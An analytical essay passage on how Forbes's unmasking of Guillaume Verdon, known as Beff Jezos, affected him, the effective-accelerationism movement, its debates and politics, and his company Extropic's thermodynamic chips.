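Some insiders probably knew of Verdon's commercial interest before Forbes reported it. According to Best of AI, he had used the persona to attract employees, investors and partners to Extropic, which would have been difficult without telling at least some of them who he was. His investors' warning that Forbes had "figured out everything" also sounds as if they already knew. If so, his anonymity hid the interest from the public while people with a stake in the company knew about it. He could have avoided this by disclosing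 under the pseudonym that he ran an AI hardware business, as a pseudonymous financial writer might disclose owning a stock.

Fridman then objected that language models were becoming good enough to run convincing anonymous accounts, so protecting every such account would also protect large numbers of bots. Verdon joked that e/acc had started in a basement, before arguing that language models should have free speech too, since they would eventually make good points about how to run civilisation. Fridman replied that swarms of bots could reduce the diversity of opinion that Verdon wanted to protect.

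Verdon then proposed that users be able to prove they are human without giving their names, and that bots be clearly labelled. Fridman wanted the labels to record who had made each bot and how. Verdon agreed that foreign adversaries use such techniques. He also suggested that these adversaries were amplifying movements for slower growth, though he admitted this was "more conspiratorial".

Certification would address the worry about bots if someone could run it without building a list of names that might leak. It also weakens Verdon's first premise. If readers are entitled to know whether a human wrote a post, some facts about an author matter when judging an idea, and a financial stake seems at least as relevant as being human.

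### The demand for a debate

After Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a scientist, his opponents wanted him to defend his views in person. He had argued with them before. Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, a podcast about the danger from AI, debated him by voice on Twitter nine months before starting the show, which puts the exchange in the autumn of 2023, shortly before the Forbes article. But a crowded audio room is better suited to quick replies than to examining one person's position at length.

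In early December the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered to debate Verdon. Verdon had previously been keen to appear on Patel's show, but he now refused to debate him in any form and accused Patel of a cryptocurrency grift. Patel offered to drop the moderator and stream the conversation live so that nobody could edit it unfairly, but Verdon still refused. He had also pulled out of an earlier debate with Dan Hendrycks, a researcher who argues that natural selection will favour AI over humans. He said he would instead debate Connor Leahy, who heads the AI safety company Conjecture and is a blunt advocate of stopping the race to build more powerful AI.

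ML Street Talk published that debate, *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, on 3 February 2024. It runs for about three hours. It lists Verdon as Beff Jezos, with his real name in brackets, and links to a Twitter account under each name.

They turned to AI only after an hour. They began with whether society should ban any technology at all, using leaded petrol as a test case. It is an awkward one for someone who trusts markets to reject harmful products, because motorists bought leaded petrol for decades while the exhaust poisoned people who had no say in the purchase. They then discussed a hypothetical method for destroying the universe by triggering "false vacuum collapse", and later whether anyone should publish the designs of F-16 fighter jets. The F-16 question bears directly on Verdon's support for open-source AI, because if some designs are too dangerous to share, the dispute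 is about whether those of powerful AI are among them.

They also argued about "is versus ought", the gap between what physics makes likely and what people should want. According to Mowshowitz's *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, Verdon briefly but clearly admitted that growth and the capture of free energy were not the only things he valued for their own sake. The concession matters because if he values other things too, he has to say how much growth he would give up for them, and thermodynamics can't determine that. The longest exchange, more than half an hour, was about institutions and regulation.

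Mowshowitz thought the debate was fair and civil, and was surprised by how similar the two men's views of the world were to each other and to his own. He said Verdon asked excellent questions, many of which had no good answer, but complained that Verdon kept making a reasonable claim, switching to a much stronger one and then retreating. Mowshowitz shares Leahy's fear of extinction, which makes his praise of Verdon more persuasive than his criticism. Leahy spent much of the first two hours questioning Verdon, so listeners learned more about the weak points in Verdon's position than in Leahy's.

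In the debate, Verdon defended a more moderate position than the one he usually posted, but the debate did not settle whether markets can keep AI safe or who should be able to limit its development. He was less moderate on Twitter afterward, where he accused Leahy of grandstanding and then of calling for violence. Mowshowitz checked the transcript and found that Leahy had been describing how the state's monopoly on force keeps competition within bounds, an ordinary idea in political theory. During the debate, Verdon had told Leahy that the wording was a mistake but had shown no real concern about it.

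Verdon has remained willing to debate, though selectively. In 2026 he told Manifold that he was "happy to debate anyone one-on-one". In April 2026, a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration* presented him under his own name opposite Buterin. Shapira complains that Verdon has avoided him since their exchange on Twitter.

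## What happened to the movement afterwards

When Forbes named Verdon, national news organisations were already trying to explain effective accelerationism to their readers. Over the next few weeks they added his legal name to their coverage, and critics looked more closely at what he had written as Beff Jezos.

### The coverage in December 2023

Kevin Roose's column came out in the New York Times on 10 December. Verdon declined an interview. Roose thought the unmasking had taken some of the mystique out of e/acc without dampening its followers' enthusiasm. He had known about the movement for roughly a year, so his impression has some value, but he formed it within nine days of the Forbes article.

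Roose quoted Verdon from a Twitter Space earlier in 2023 that an audience member had transcribed. Verdon had said that friends who worked on powerful technologies got depressed because "the whole system tells them that they are bad", and that he wanted an ideology in which engineers and builders were heroes. Roose attributed the remark to Guillaume Verdon, a 31-year-old physicist. Once Forbes had linked the two names, journalists could attach Verdon's legal name to anything he had said under the pseudonym, including remarks he made when he expected to stay anonymous.

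CNBC published an explainer on 17 December, which survives in NBC Chicago's reprint, *The techno-optimists and doomsdayers inside Silicon Valley's most dangerous AI debate*. Andreessen had put Based Beff Jezos, under that name, on a list of patron saints in October, but CNBC reported that he had called Verdon the "patron saint of techno-optimism". CNBC also quoted a post in which Verdon called his exposure "a new beginning for e/acc" and promised to "use my credentials to provide backing for our community's interests". That promise is hard to reconcile with his reason for being anonymous, which was that people should judge ideas without looking at the author's record.

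Verdon's face got less attention than his name. The New Atlantis printed a photograph of him, but he had posted it on Twitter himself the day after the Forbes article. The pictures in the CNBC explainer show Sam Altman, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and Rishi Sunak with Elon Musk.

On 2 December, the day after the Forbes article, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo warned against the movement while speaking at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. *'We cannot let China get these chips'* (Martin, 2023) reports that she asked for more money to enforce export controls on advanced chips. She also mentioned a Silicon Valley view she called "effective acceleration", getting the name slightly wrong, and linked it to the old slogan "move fast and break things". "We can't embrace that with AI, it's too dangerous," she said, as quoted in The National Interest's *Commerce Secretary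 Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging*.

Despite the timing, the Forbes article may not have prompted Raimondo's remark. She was objecting to an attitude and did not mention Verdon in that passage, and she could easily have picked up the phrase from coverage of the OpenAI crisis two weeks earlier. Still, it mattered that she had heard of e/acc, because her department had just gained new responsibilities under President Biden's executive order on AI.

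Dylan Dean, the software engineer who wrote the National Interest piece, replied that if AI is that dangerous, it is even more important for the United States to stay ahead of China. This common accelerationist argument assumes that the main danger is a rival getting the technology first. Being first doesn't help much if the danger is that nobody can control it.

### Whether Verdon accepted human replacement

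Zvi Mowshowitz said he wrote about Beff Jezos when he did because of the exposure. People were talking about Jezos, who was openly acknowledging his identity, so it seemed a good time to set down what he believed. His stated reason is unusually direct evidence that the exposure had an effect.

Mowshowitz concluded that Verdon was willing to see AI replace humanity and thought this would be good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has warned for two decades that AI could cause human extinction, interpreted Verdon's views the same way. He said he could in theory debate Verdon but wasn't sure what they would debate, since they seemed to agree about which actions would lead to which outcomes and to disagree only about whether the outcome was terrible. Peter Park, an AI researcher at MIT who directs the advocacy group Stakeout.AI, told Roose that e/acc was "a dangerous unaccountable ideology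 inspired by replacing humanity with AI".

These critics can cite several passages in the manifesto. It disclaims any allegiance to biology and describes some of the movement, Jezos included, as "post-humanists". It compares attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. It also argues that humans would never have existed if earlier species had been afraid of evolving into something else, though many of those species are now extinct.

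Readers who thought the critics had misread Verdon pointed to other passages. The manifesto tells people not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which are highly capable but feel nothing, because evolution and thermodynamics would put them at a disadvantage. One reader's friend, who identified with neither camp, described e/acc as a belief in alignment by default, in which markets would punish an AI that killed people because killing them would destroy so much value. On this reading, Verdon would be glad for conscious AI to carry on if an asteroid wiped out humanity or people stopped having children, but he doesn't expect AI to kill people.

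Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether competition will reliably favour minds that are conscious and care about others. If it will, building them quickly looks much less reckless. The manifesto offers no evidence for this prediction beyond an appeal to thermodynamics. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked for a citation, and added that people who expect unconscious "zombies" to win don't have much evidence either. Even if the prediction is right, a conscious AI could still push humans aside.

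Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky were right that the manifesto does not require that biological humans survive, but the text does not support the stronger claim that Verdon wanted humans to die out. He later admitted to Connor Leahy that he valued things besides growth, which also fits the milder reading. The surveys Mowshowitz mentioned suggest that most followers never held the position he attributed to Verdon. Mowshowitz urged them to drop the label and state their own, more reasonable views.

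Mowshowitz expected people to have moved on from the e/acc label to another within a year, and the writer Alexey Guzey predicted that e/acc would be gone by the end of 2024. The term was still in use after the presidential election that November.

### E/acc and American politics

In the winter of 2023–24 the movement wasn't aligned with either party. The New Atlantis described an informal Twitter poll in which e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right. Jezos said at the time that the previous culture war had been between left and right, and that the choice was now between acceleration and degrowth. The poll is weak evidence, since anyone could vote in it, but the result fits how Jezos was presenting the movement.

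Donald Trump's victory in November 2024 brought in a government friendlier to accelerationist ideas. Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism (e/acc) by name after the election. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, welcomed the prospect of less red tape. Levie's comment shows that he agreed with the movement on regulation, but many executives wanted lighter regulation long before e/acc existed, so it doesn't show that the movement persuaded him.

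According to RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026), e/acc had gained support among Silicon Valley technologists and the new right by May 2026, and its supporters wanted to deregulate nuclear power and nanotechnology as well as AI.

The alliance with Trump also disappointed some people. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applies the movement's own insult to the president it had helped to support, and the line beneath the headline accuses effective accelerationists of methodically shooting off their own toes. 404 Media is a critical outlet and plainly enjoyed making the point. Verdon's company, Extropic, was warmer toward the administration. In an announcement about its chips, it praised a "new American nuclear renaissance" and credited Trump's executive orders of May 2025 with spurring it. But the announcement was about government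 support for Extropic, so the company had good reason to praise the administration.

Verdon became more partisan, or at least more openly so. On 2 November 2026, the day before the midterm elections, a Wired article on the online right's final campaign messages covered a post in which Verdon said that the Democratic Party was allying with "Islamo-Communists" to destroy the United States. Three years earlier, he had described the conflict between left and right as the old culture war.

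Forbes is unlikely to have caused this shift, since much of the technology industry's leadership moved towards Trump in the same period, including people who had always used their own names. But the identification did change who has to answer for such a post. In 2022 it would have come from an anonymous account that nobody could publicly connect with a company, whereas in 2026 a customer, employee or government official could connect it with Extropic in seconds.

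### Extropic's chips

Extropic had little technology to show in December 2023. On 29 October 2025 it presented a working test chip, X0, and a desktop machine built around it, XTR-0.

A generative AI model learns a probability distribution and then draws samples from it to produce images or text. Ordinary processors are built to give the same answer every time, so they imitate randomness with extra arithmetic. Extropic's chips use their own natural electrical noise instead. Verdon argued for this approach in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a large computing society, saying that AI is "all about shaping probability distributions".

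The type of model that suits this hardware best is an energy-based model. It gives every possible configuration x of its variables a number E(x), which physicists would call an energy, and makes low-energy configurations more likely:

probability of x ∝ e^(−E(x))

Suppose each variable is a bit. Training adjusts the connections between bits until the low-energy configurations look like the training data. To produce something new, the machine repeatedly sets each bit at random, with odds that depend on its neighbours. After enough updates, the pattern of bits is a sample from the distribution. On a graphics processor, each update takes a calculation and a generated random number. In a thermodynamic chip, a noisy circuit can produce the random bit directly, and a control voltage sets the odds.

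XTR-0 pairs these chips with conventional ones. Extropic's *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025) describes an ordinary processor, a reprogrammable chip called an FPGA, and two sockets for boards that carry the new hardware. The company also released THRML, a software library for programming or simulating such chips. Extropic's *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025) reports circuits that perform sampling tasks with orders of magnitude less energy than existing ones.

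By the summer of 2026, Extropic (2026) had shipped XTR-0 to early adopters. It had also published papers on image-like generative models and drug discovery, which estimated that a chip like its planned Z1 would be several orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than graphics processors. These results are projections, since early access to Z1 is not due until 2027, and they apply to tasks that suit the hardware. A language model that already runs well on graphics processors would not necessarily save as much energy.

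Extropic also has a non-binding letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for research funding under the CHIPS programme, which subsidises American semiconductors. The department's previous secretary had warned against Verdon's movement. Verdon had told Fridman that he wanted a "separation of AI and state", which is hard to reconcile with a state subsidy for his AI hardware company. The public can notice this tension only because it knows who runs Extropic. Verdon could answer that he was mostly worried about governments and large AI companies shutting out smaller competitors, and Extropic is one of those competitors.

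### The feared harms and the gains

Verdon feared that opponents would use his name to silence him, but they evidently failed. He took part in podcasts and debates for the next three years and was still posting provocatively in November 2026. In July 2026 he talked openly on Manifold about how he had designed Beff Jezos, which suggests that he no longer needed the disguise. Nobody else can know what he decided not to post, but he doesn't seem to be holding back.

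Verdon's investors sent worried messages at first, but their pressure doesn't seem to have gone further. They were unlikely to object to his opinions, because Garry Tan had publicly endorsed the movement and the company's release, reposted by TechPowerUp, also lists Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor known for his hostility to regulators and the press. Verdon was still chief executive in March 2024. A founder backed by a pension fund or a cautious corporation might have fared much worse, so his experience is a poor guide to how exposure would affect others.

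Supporters of anonymity also worried that journalists would expose more accounts. Bayeslord, the movement's other main voice, kept his pseudonym through the coverage that December, and The New Atlantis still used it in an essay that gave Verdon's real name. Forbes had argued that influence justified naming the person behind an account, and Bayeslord was influential too. Nobody exposed him in those weeks, which is some evidence against the worry that Forbes's article would lead to more exposures. But he may have left fewer clues, or may have had no company to interest journalists.

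Verdon clearly became better known and could now speak as a physicist and founder. It's much less clear that fame brought him money. Investors had almost certainly committed the $14.1 million before the article came out, and the Commerce Department became interested after Extropic had built hardware.

Like Extropic, Normal Computing was founded in 2022 and works on thermodynamic chips, but none of its founders, who came from Google and Palantir, led an internet movement. Fortune (2026) reported that it raised $50 million in March 2026. The comparison is imperfect because Normal also develops software that helps other firms design chips, and a later funding round is usually larger than a seed round. Still, Normal's success shows that a start-up could attract substantial funding for this technology without a famous founder. By 2026 investors were worried about how much electricity AI consumes,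 which would have helped Extropic even if nobody had heard of Beff Jezos.

### Why cause is hard to assign

Andreessen's manifesto, the San Francisco party, the OpenAI crisis, the Forbes article and the Fridman interview all came between mid-October and the end of December 2023. Anything that happened to the movement in 2024 could have resulted from any of these events or from the general excitement about AI.

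Most journalists writing at the time explained the movement through people or events other than the Forbes report. In February 2024, The Independent explained it through the OpenAI crisis, as Citation Needed had done earlier. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) introduced e/acc that month through Andreessen and his manifesto, as did RealClearBooks more than two years later. 404 Media mentioned Beff Jezos only after Andreessen, and by his pseudonym. If Verdon's unmasking had transformed the movement, journalists would probably have used his real name more often when explaining its origins.

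The interviews and debates that followed the identification were about Verdon as much as about e/acc, and their hosts could present him as a scientist and founder only because people now knew his name. But he might have come forward anyway. His company, Extropic, would eventually have had to leave stealth to hire people and sell chips, and it would have been hard to hide for long that its chief executive ran one of the best-known accounts in Silicon Valley.

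Daily follower counts for @BasedBeffJezos would show whether growth sped up after Altman's firing, the Forbes article or the Fridman interview, but the only firm figure is 50,000, which the account had just passed when Forbes named its owner. The audience figure for Twitter Spaces is less useful because it is a maximum reached at some point by December.

Bayeslord's account would make a reasonable control. Both men helped found the movement and gained from the attention to Andreessen and OpenAI, but Forbes named only Verdon. Suppose that Beff Jezos gained 40% more followers in December and Bayeslord gained 15%. The 25-percentage-point difference would be a rough estimate of what the naming added, including the effect of the interviews that followed from it. Beff Jezos was the bigger account and might have been growing faster anyway, and some of his new followers would have found Bayeslord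 through him.
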